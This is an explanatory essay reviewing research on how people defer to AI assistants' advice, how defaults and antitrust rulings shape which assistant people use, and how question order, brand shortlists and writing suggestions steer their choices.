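Study 2 added time pressure. People working alone got 46.9% of problems right with no deadline and 32.6% right with 30 seconds per problem. When the chatbot was correct, people who used it at least twice got 80.0% right with no deadline and 71.3% right with one. When it was faulty, such users got only 12.1% right under the deadline. Time pressure lowered accuracy both with and without the chatbot's help, but it didn't make people noticeably more likely to follow a faulty answer or clearly change how much a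 correct one helped.

In Study 3, some participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether their answer was correct.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was correct | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was faulty | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Got the problem right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
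| Got the problem right with a faulty chatbot available | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With financial incentives and feedback, the override rate for faulty answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of the correct answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, but they still accepted most of the faulty ones. Using a faulty chatbot lowered people's scores by about 12 points compared with working alone, and by 19 points when they had incentives and feedback. The gap grew because incentives and feedback improved unaided work more than they improved resistance to bad advice. Everyone who received the incentives also received feedback, so the study can't separate their effects.

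### When nobody says "I don't know"

People who can't answer a question may still recognize that they can't. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how AI affects that judgment. The experiments used six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Several stronger models answered most of the questions correctly, so the experiments measure people's behavior, not the accuracy of today's assistants.

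Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. In Study 1a, they did so 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so Study 1b used saved answers instead, and the share was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

Studies 2 to 4 tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. Study 3 repeated these terms with every question. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results.

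| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI was available, people with money at stake asked for advice less often (on 4.5 of the six questions in Study 3, compared with 5.3 without stakes) and got more answers right. They still rarely abstained. Stakes made people a little more cautious whether or not they had AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on abstaining, but they found no sign of that in any of the three studies.

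The advice did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Without stakes, people answered correctly 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% of the time with AI, so some of them must have dropped a correct answer that they had or could have reached. This is unusual because, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, people typically move only about a third of the way towards advice they receive (a weight of advice of roughly 0.33). People with AI were also more confident, despite being less accurate. In Study 2 without stakes, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people working alone.

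### Whether deferring is a mistake

Participants in these experiments had no way of knowing that the researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong. They probably knew from experience that assistants are usually right, which would give them good reason to follow the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the results, because their AI was nearly always wrong. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person could know when making it, and the researchers didn't control how accurate participants thought the AI was.

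Shaw and Nave accept part of this objection, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's article about their research, *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), says that deferring to AI may be "entirely rational" on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

The payments in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments favor the objection. If a participant thinks an answer has probability p of being right, then

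expected gain from answering = $0.10 × p − $0.10 × (1 − p)

The expected payment for answering is positive whenever p is above 50%, and abstaining pays nothing. In Study 2, people who had both AI and stakes reported average confidence of 73.5. At that level, an answer earns 4.7 cents on average, so they were right to give one. Without stakes, a wrong answer costs nothing, and even a wild guess is at least as good as a blank. The payments don't easily explain the behavior of people who had stakes but no AI. Their confidence averaged only 37.7, yet they abstained on just 21% of the questions.

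People with AI were right 17% of the time and wrong about 81% of the time, so they lost roughly 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI. The people with AI made a reasonable choice given their confidence, but that confidence was far too high.

### What feedback changes

Whether that confidence was reasonable depends partly on how people respond to evidence about an assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this over a series of conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of these questions with an adviser and answered them again. In most of the experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers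 had chosen.

In the third experiment, 420 students each had four conversations with an adviser that argued either always for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. Only some students found out the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked a question that the student had answered correctly with great confidence (95% on average) and had the adviser argue against that answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer after a full conversation.

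| Adviser's record so far | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students trusted the adviser with the good record much more. Without it, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. This partly supports the objection, because people who learn that an assistant has been wrong do rely on it less. But feedback also has a drawback, because students who had seen the adviser be right four times were the most likely to accept its wrong answer to the fifth question.

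Trust began high and fell when people saw errors. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, a GPT-5 adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. A good record didn't significantly raise either figure. It can also be reasonable for high initial trust to fade slowly. Suppose a student starts out trusting AI as much as if she had seen it answer 19 of 20 questions correctly. If it then makes four errors in a row, that is equivalent to 19 right answers out of 24, so she can still reasonably expect it to be right 79% of the time.

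This explanation works less well for students who gave up answers they held with 95% confidence. On a two-option question, someone who is 95% sure should switch on an adviser's word alone only if she thinks the adviser is right more than 95% of the time. A few students may have thought so. Others may have doubted their own confidence, reasonably, since students in these experiments got only about half of the original questions right. But when the adviser stated the wrong answer with no conversation and no feedback, only 16% to 19% of students switched. Switching was much more common after a conversation, which suggests that the adviser's false arguments were the main cause and that much apparent deference may be persuasion. The comparison isn't perfect, because students in the short version knew that the hint came from an "experimental AI assistant".

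Students without feedback also failed to learn from their own disagreements with the adviser. In the earlier conversations they accepted 81% of its correct positions but only 48% of its false ones, so they could often tell when it was wrong. Yet those who had repeatedly rejected a bad adviser's claims trusted it no less on the final question, when a careful reasoner would have trusted it less.

Many people who follow a wrong answer are therefore acting sensibly on a false belief about the AI, so "surrender" is a harsh word for it. The belief still does harm, and people get little feedback in everyday life that would correct it. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly ask about things they don't already know, and that the results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many causes. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear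 to the same degree when the AI is usually right. Telling participants the assistant's true accuracy before an experiment would separate the effect of false beliefs from that of reluctance to think.

### Questions without a right answer

Many of the questions people take to an assistant, unlike puzzles and film trivia, have no correct answer, and people seem choosier about advice on those. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Each person chose among three AI advisers built around that person's values, as measured by a questionnaire. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, appealed to the value the person ranked higher but recommended the option that value seemed to count against.

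Participants then considered giving the advisers new tasks. They chose none of the three advisers in 12% of cases when the task was only to advise, and in 38% when the adviser would act on the person's behalf. One possible reason, based on the checking rule, is that it is too late to check once an AI has acted. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people may be less cautious when a real task is tedious.

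### What makes people look twice

An intervention can make people follow an AI less without making them better at spotting its errors. Suppose a delay before each answer makes people 20 percentage points less likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers people reject an extra 10 wrong ones and an extra 190 right ones. The delay helps only if the average benefit of rejecting a wrong answer is more than 19 times the average harm of rejecting a right one. A better intervention widens the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. Incentives and feedback did this in Shaw and Nave's Study 3, where the gap grew from about 8 percentage points to 35.

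Adding effort or delay in this way is called friction. Cognitive forcing is a more deliberate version that makes people think before they can act on advice, typically by having them decide for themselves first. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, research by Buçinca at Harvard found that forcing helped most among people who already tended to think things through, though they may have needed it least.

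Deciding first doesn't fully protect people either. All of Jones and colleagues' participants committed to an answer and rated their confidence before they met the adviser, and many still changed their minds. They might have been easier to sway without that step, but the experiments had no comparison group that skipped it. Requiring a click to see the advice doesn't seem to make much difference. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had to request advice in Study 3 and got it automatically in Study 4, and when there were no stakes, they almost never abstained in either study.

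In the research they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which an intervention made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, five in which it made them worse, and six in which it had no clear effect.

Explanations, a popular remedy for overreliance, can backfire. Blanchard and colleagues report that an explanation alone can lead people to rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. The checking rule accounts for the difference. A source makes checking easier because the traveler can click through to the hotel's own page. An explanation may only make her more confident in the answer, which gives her less reason to check without making it easier to do so.

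General warnings do little to reduce the influence of AI answers. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, medical students took just as much diagnostic advice from ChatGPT when they saw a notice that it can make mistakes. In another, an intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the specific false claims they read. Jones and colleagues told their participants to think critically because the adviser might be wrong, and Colombatto and colleagues showed theirs a reminder to check important information.

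A warning may not protect the company that issues it, either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal ruling that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Such rulings shift some of the loss from a customer who didn't check to the company, which has more power to prevent the error.

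Specific warnings look more promising, though the evidence is still thin. In one set of experiments that Blanchard and colleagues review, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. If a note says that an assistant's hotel prices are often out of date, the traveler can check just the prices, which takes her a minute instead of twenty.

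## How defaults decide which AI people hear from

The Lisbon traveler asked the assistant that came with her phone and didn't compare its answer with another assistant's. A different phone would have come with a different assistant, which might have ranked a different hotel first. If people mostly accept what an assistant tells them, whoever sets the default has considerable influence over which hotels they book, even if a better assistant is available.

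### Why people keep what they are given

Researchers usually give three causes for default effects. One is effort. To replace her phone's assistant, the traveler would have to think of doing so, choose another, install it and find the right settings menu.

People also stick with a default because they take it as a recommendation. An employee who finds Microsoft's Copilot already built into Word may assume that her employer has vetted it.

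The third cause is that people use the default as the reference point for judging alternatives, and they weigh losses from that point more heavily than gains of the same size. Suppose a rival assistant is better at finding restaurants but can't read the traveler's calendar. She may see switching as losing calendar access, even though she would hardly have missed it if she had started with the rival.

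*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* reports this as people choosing a preselected option 27 percent more, which makes sense if read as percentage points. For example, a shift of 0.68 would take an option from about 37% of choices to 63%. Effects tended to be larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

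Results varied widely around this average. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that about 98% of the variation in the meta-analysis reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. Their own research suggests that defaults have more influence on people who decide quickly. This may apply to AI assistants, since few people spend long deciding which one should answer when they press a button on their phone.

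The 0.68 may also be too high. Journals prefer studies that find an effect, so averages of published results tend to exaggerate it. Researchers have disagreed about how much this publication bias affects estimates for nudges, a broader group of interventions that change how people see their options without removing any of them. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 and reported moderate publication bias. Szászi and colleagues then corrected for the bias in another way and got an average of roughly zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) put the average at 0.04.

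The research methods blog Data Colada objected that averaging such different interventions is meaningless. According to PsyPost, Maier and colleagues acknowledged that some nudges might work even if the average one doesn't. Szászi and colleagues exempted defaults from their doubts. Default effects are therefore better supported than nudges in general, but 0.68 is a poor guide to any particular case, and experiments with real products are more informative.

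### Paying Google users to try Bing

The closest field evidence comes from web search. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American desktop users in March and April 2024 and recorded their searches with a browser extension. About 96% of the 1,461 people in the final analysis used Google. The researchers wanted to know how many preferred Google, how many had never got around to switching, and how many didn't know what the alternative was like.

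They randomly assigned Google users to four main groups. The last column shows the average share of searches each group made on Bing near the end of the two-month experiment.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | about 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
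| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

People in the Active Choice group could not overlook the question, and switching took them no effort, but only 1.2% chose Bing. Almost all the others at least believed they preferred Google. Effort and inattention are therefore not the only things keeping people on Google.

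The Switch Bonus group faced the same choice after a chance to use Bing. Of those who had accepted $10 to switch, 33% kept Bing when the payments stopped. In the exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. They had preferred Google partly because they had never tried anything else.

People in the Default Change group had to remember to switch back, so inertia could keep them on Bing. The 18-point gap between this group and the Switch Bonus group overstates the effect of inertia, because more people accepted the two-day offer. Among those who accepted and met the terms, Bing's final share was still higher in the Default Change group (46%) than in the Switch Bonus group (35%). Of the Default Change users who stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they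 wanted to keep Bing.

Allcott and colleagues built these forces into a model of how many people leave a default. In simplified form,

rival's share = share of users who ever pay attention × share of those who expect to gain by switching

They estimated that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice, so the first term is 0.66. If half of all users would be happier with a rival, its share would be only 33% (0.66 × 0.5), even if every user who paid attention knew exactly how good it was. If those users underestimated the rival, the second term would fall too, and its share would be even smaller. They found that the effort of changing the setting was negligible.

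The quality of the results made little difference. For half of the Google users offered $10, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page, so the worst came first. These users rated Bing lower than the others did, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. A company that holds the default may therefore lose few users if its product gets somewhat worse.

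Search engines differ from assistants in ways that could matter. People can compare several results on a search page, whereas an assistant may offer one answer. They may also find it harder to leave an assistant they have told about their family and job than to leave a search engine. The participants were paid survey-takers on desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. They also didn't seem to be using computers managed by an employer, where changing the default may be difficult or forbidden. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had been a litigation consultant for Google.

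### AI that people never asked for

A person can also get AI advice without deciding to consult an assistant. If the traveler types "quiet hotels in Lisbon near the river" into Google, an AI summary may appear above the links. Reading it takes almost no effort, and she has to scroll past it to avoid it. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, few people said "I don't know" after receiving advice this way.

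The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. Summaries appeared for 8% of one- or two-word searches but for 53% of searches with ten words or more. Google has expanded its AI features since then, so the current shares are probably higher.

When a summary appeared, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was none. Links to sources can make a summary easier to check, but people clicked on one in just 1% of visits with a summary. They also ended their browsing more often after seeing a summary (26% of visits, against 16% without one).

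Browsing logs are more reliable than a survey because they record what people did, but they don't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google shows summaries mainly for long searches and questions, and many of those have short answers that people could have read on the results page even without a summary. Randomly hiding the summaries from some users would be a stronger test.

Randomized experiments have tested how the order of ordinary search results affects clicks. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order cut the top link's click rate by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 24%. *An engine not a camera* (2024) used another browser extension to rearrange results on Google and Bing, to measure how much power a search engine has over where people go, and also found that the arrangement changed what people clicked. These experiments didn't involve AI summaries,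 but they make it plausible that whatever a search engine puts at the top of the page will get much of the attention.

Companies also build assistants into products that people already use for other things. Google builds Gemini into Android phones, Microsoft puts Copilot in its office software, and Meta has added a button for its assistant to WhatsApp, which has billions of users. Someone writing a difficult message in WhatsApp can ask Meta AI for help in a second or two, while asking ChatGPT means opening another app and explaining the situation. The default saves her a little effort every time she asks, as well as the one-time trouble of changing a setting.

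### Paying to be the default

Companies pay for defaults because they bring in users who wouldn't otherwise have come:

value of a default = extra users × earnings per user

Suppose a company sells 50 million phones. If 60% of owners would use a certain assistant when it is preset, but only 20% would seek it out, being the default brings the assistant's developer 20 million extra users. At $15 per user per year, they are worth $300 million a year. The phone maker can charge the developer much of that if other developers also want to be the default.

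Under its search deals, Google pays phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers, often with a share of its advertising revenue. Allcott and colleagues cite a court finding that these payments total about $26 billion a year. According to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, the deals made Google the preset search engine on billions of devices and in many cases barred partners from preinstalling a competitor.

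Allcott and colleagues argue that paying to be the preset search engine lets Google benefit from users' mistaken beliefs about Bing as well as from their inertia. A person who never encounters Bing can't discover that she likes it.

Google has used the same kind of deal for AI. During the 2025 trial over remedies, a Google executive testified that the company had begun paying Samsung that January to preinstall Gemini on its phones. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would power a new version of Siri, Apple's assistant. In this deal, Apple reportedly pays Google. Someone who asks Siri for a hotel may then get an answer that depends on Google's technology without having chosen that technology or knowing they are using it.

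### What the Google judgment changed

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through exclusive distribution deals. By the time he considered remedies, chatbots had become serious competitors. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that Google "cannot be permitted to leverage its dominance in general search" in the market for generative AI. The remedies therefore cover AI products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics, such as Gemini, but not AI tools that only sort photos.

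The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta issued on December 5, 2025, sets these main limits on deals for Gemini in the United States:

- Google can't make a phone maker preinstall Gemini in order to license Google Play, the app store that most Android users depend on.
- It can't make payments or licenses conditional on a phone maker or carrier refusing to carry a rival assistant.
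- It can't tie a payment for presetting Gemini to the placement of its search engine or browser, or to Gemini's placement on another device.
- Any agreement that pays for placement must end within a year.

Similar rules apply to Apple. Google may pay to be the default in Siri, but it can't make that payment depend on being the default in Apple's Safari browser. Apple must also be free to promote other assistants.

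Mehta rejected a complete ban on payments because he expected it to harm other companies. He also declined to require choice screens, which ask users to pick a product from a list, or to make Google sell its Chrome browser. To prevent a lasting hold on the default, he instead limited default contracts to one year. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) notes that the limit gives AI rivals a regular chance to compete for the best positions.

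A chance to bid is worth less to a company that earns less from each user. In the phone example, suppose a start-up would gain the same 20 million users but earn only $5 from each. It could offer at most $100 million a year, while Google could offer up to $300 million. Google could win the auction every year, even without an exclusive contract. A phone maker might still choose the start-up if the start-up's assistant were better or if the phone maker wanted to depend less on Google.

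State governments have made a related argument on appeal, saying Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) also criticizes the court for leaving Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed a brief supporting the government.

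The judgment also requires Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results for up to five years. AI companies such as OpenAI could use these to improve their products. Allcott and colleagues doubt that user data would help much. They estimate that Google's click data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8% and have almost no effect on market shares, though they call this part of their analysis speculative.

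Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly verdict. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9. They are still arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the remedies. The terms that cover Gemini could become stricter, or disappear if Google wins.

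### Cases in Europe

European authorities have been more concerned with access. In October 2025, Meta announced new terms for businesses on WhatsApp that would bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots starting in January 2026. Users would still have Meta AI in the app, but could no longer message ChatGPT there. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own investigation.

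Under those terms, a WhatsApp user who preferred ChatGPT could not switch to it within the app, so the dispute is about more than a preset option. She would have to leave WhatsApp every time she wanted to use ChatGPT, which takes more effort, whatever she thinks of its answers.

Android users may be able to switch to another assistant but lose some features by doing so. An assistant is more useful if it can respond to a spoken phrase, read what is on the screen or operate other apps, and Google controls access to those functions. In January 2026, the European Commission began proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

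### Do people keep good defaults because they are good?

Google argues that people use its products because they prefer them. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," its lawyers wrote in the appeal, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

Allcott and colleagues' experiment gives this argument considerable support. Before trying Bing, 61% of participants said Google was a lot better, and a group offered $25 to switch still made about a quarter of its searches on Google. Given the same choice between the two, almost no Google users switched to Bing and 14% of Bing users switched to Google, though the groups of Bing users were small. The researchers estimate that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave consumers worse off by an average of $73 each per year, because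 many people who strongly prefer Google would not switch back.

ChatGPT's popularity also supports Google's argument. Most of its users had to find its website or download the app, while Google could put Gemini in front of people who already used its phones and search engine. A default doesn't prevent people from seeking out a product they have heard of and want. However, ChatGPT may be an unusual case because it had a head start and enormous publicity, which a better but little-known assistant would lack.

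People judge the alternatives partly by what they have tried, and the default affects what they try, which weakens the argument. Using Bing for two weeks raised its later share from 2.5% to 22%. The preferences people expressed beforehand were real, but those people knew one product much better than the other. A phone's default assistant may also be good partly because it has access that its rivals lack. If so, a comparison in which users keep the default will understate how well a rival could do with the same access.

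Choice screens address only part of this problem. The EU's case against Google over Android led to a choice screen for search engines, but Allcott and colleagues cite research by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo that found only small effects. Allcott and colleagues' own model predicts that a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's market share by 1.3 percentage points. In Russia, by contrast, Yandex's share on Android phones rose substantially after a similar remedy. Most Russians already knew Yandex, so the screen offered them a familiar product they might want.

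Choice screens can help people who want to switch and haven't got around to it, but they do little for someone who recognizes only one of the five names shown. Allcott and colleagues suggest making a rival to Google the default at first and showing a choice screen later, once people have used the rival. They estimate that this would lower Google's share by 15 percentage points while leaving consumers about as well off as before. For AI assistants, a trial of a week or two might not be enough. A traveler could learn whether she liked an assistant's writing, but she might book only one hotel in that time, and she would still know little about the hotels it left out.

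## How shortlists, questions and buying agents narrow the choice

The Lisbon traveler's assistant cuts several hundred hotels to three, puts one on top, describes a street as "lively" rather than "noisy", and asks about her budget before anything else. Any of these can change what she books.

### Two opening questions, two restaurants

On her first evening, the traveler asks where to eat. There are four restaurants nearby, and the table shows how much she would enjoy each on a scale from 0 to 10. She doesn't know these scores and has only a rough sense of how much she likes each type of place.

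| | Casual | Formal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Meat | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the assistant first asks "Meat or fish?", she says meat, which suits her slightly better on average. When it then asks "Casual or formal?", she says formal and eats at the steakhouse (8). If it starts with "Casual or formal?", she says casual, then fish, and eats at the fish grill (9). The assistant asks the same two questions both times, and she answers honestly. If the steakhouse earned the company more, the company could send her there just by having the assistant ask "Meat or fish?" first, and she would probably enjoy her dinner.

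The example follows a mathematical model in *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026). The researchers, now at Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, did much of the work at Google Research. In the model, each question splits the options into groups. The user picks the group with the highest average value to her, and the assistant keeps splitting the chosen group until one option is left. The company knows what it earns from each option but not what she likes.

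In this model, the user always ends up with an option at least as good for her as the average of all the options. Whenever the assistant splits a group, at least one part has an average as high as the whole group's, and she picks the part with the highest average, so the average of her remaining options never falls. The assistant therefore can't steer the traveler to the casual meat restaurant (4) or the formal fish restaurant (1), because both are below her overall average of 5.5. But it can steer her to any option above that average with a single question, such as "Do you want the steakhouse, or something else?" The other three restaurants average 4.7, so she takes the steakhouse. Among several hundred hotels, many would be above average for her, so the assistant would have a lot of room to steer her.

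The company has to guess a user's tastes. If it always proposes its most profitable option first, some users will turn that down and end up with the one it earns least from. Banchio and colleagues prove that any fixed plan can leave a company with a tiny fraction of what it could have earned had it known the user's tastes. Choosing at random which option to propose, with suitable odds, guarantees it at least 1/(n − 1) of that amount on average, where n is the number of options. That is a third for four restaurants and about 0.3% for 300 hotels. These are worst cases, and a company would usually do better.

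In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio discusses calls for full algorithmic transparency and argues that a fully predictable algorithm is also fragile. In the model, though, the fragility lies in the company's payoff, which users have little reason to protect unless the company's interests match their own.

The model also covers a company that can leave options out. If the user doesn't know about the omitted options and won't go elsewhere, the company does best by showing her only its most profitable one. If she might leave and the company can't tell how good her alternative is, omitting options risks losing her, so its best policy gives every option some chance of appearing. A traveler who is willing to use a booking site instead therefore gets a fairer list even when she doesn't use one.

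Real diners are less passive than the user in this model. The traveler could answer the first question with "fish if it's casual, steak if it's formal" and get the fish grill either way. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) also examines how a shopping agent can influence shoppers through its choice of questions, but its shoppers are simulated, and it warns that simulated users are not reliable stand-ins for people. Neither study shows how much the order of questions changes what real people choose.

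### Which names make the list

There is more evidence about which brands assistants name. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 questions to three models in March 2025. The questions covered ten topics, including hotel chains and laptops, and nine kinds of user, such as people on a budget or concerned about the environment. The researchers extracted the top five recommendations from each answer and looked for the name that appeared most often for each model.

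Averaged over the ten topics, the favorite appeared in 71% of answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 76% from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70% from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Marriott was the favorite for hotels in all three models, appearing in 77% of GPT-4o's answers and 42.5% of DeepSeek's. GPT-4o named American hotel chains about three times as often as European ones.

Rienecker and colleagues conclude that the models favor American companies more than those companies' global position justifies. Some of their comparisons are weak. They compare the models' suggestions for weekend trips, which were mostly American cities, with the cities that get the most international visitors, but few people fly to another continent for a weekend. The questions were in English and often gave no location, so it may have been reasonable to answer as if an American were asking. All three models are also well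 out of date, and an answer that includes Marriott can still include four other chains.

A more recent study points to less concentration. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) recorded which brands three AI systems named in response to 250 queries in five industries. On average, the top three of the ten brands sampled in each industry received half of the recommendations, whereas an even split would have given them 30%. Still, the recommendations in every industry were less concentrated than the study's benchmark.

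The three systems agreed on the top brand for 57% of the queries. If they had named their usual brands regardless of the request, they would have agreed on only 6%, so the wording of the request matters. Because they disagreed on the other 43%, a traveler who asks a second assistant has a fair chance of getting a different first choice. Assistants are harsher on companies than web search is, because their answers have no second page from which a hotel can work its way up, as it can on Google.

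Unknown brands have the most trouble getting onto shortlists. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models chose among ten skincare products that differed only in name. One name was a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the researchers had invented the other nine. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The researchers call this a complete monopoly, but a shopper might choose the same way, since a familiar name is some evidence that a product exists and that somebody will answer complaints about it. Because the products were otherwise identical, even a slight preference for the real brand could have decided every trial, so the result doesn't show how much cheaper or better an unknown product would have to be to win.

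According to *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), people who describe their needs may be shown brands that a general request would have left out. The paper also notes that repeating a request can produce different names, so a hotel owner who asks an assistant once and finds his hotel missing has learned very little about how often the assistant recommends it.

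### Suggested words

An assistant that offers to finish a person's sentences narrows her choice of words, which can also affect her opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a model set up to favor one side. People who received these suggestions argued for the model's side more often, and they also tended to favor that side in a later survey.

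Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found a similar shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them made no clear difference. Similar arguments had less effect when people read them as fixed text, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift. Perhaps people come to believe what they have just written. The researchers slanted the suggestions on purpose and measured opinions soon afterwards. Their experiments therefore show that this kind of influence is possible, but don't establish that ordinary writing tools have it or that it lasts.

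### An alert or an instruction

An assistant can help by recommending an option or by pointing out something to consider. For example, it can tell a traveler to pay attention to street noise before she books, and leave the list as it is. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, compared these two kinds of help in chess, where computers give excellent advice and researchers can score every move.

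About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it marked those moments as important but did not suggest a move (an attention signal). In the rest, players had no help.

Both kinds of signal were better than no help. The action signal, which told players the move, improved that move the most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following moves. The attention signal, which alerted players without giving the move, improved the move less, but players also played better afterwards. Strong players gained the most from alerts, which gave them more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move, while weaker players often needed to be told it.

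Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes partly to reduced effort. Another cause may be that a player who follows a computer's move reaches a position she didn't plan for and has to work out the idea behind it while her clock runs. Either way, correct advice left people less prepared for the next decision. This matters much more for a doctor, or for an investor who will have to manage whatever she buys, than for someone booking a hotel, who usually has no further decisions to make.

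### When an agent makes the choice

An AI agent can take over the whole task. A traveler can say "book me something quiet" and receive a confirmation without seeing a shortlist. The agent still processes one, usually on a page designed to influence human shoppers.

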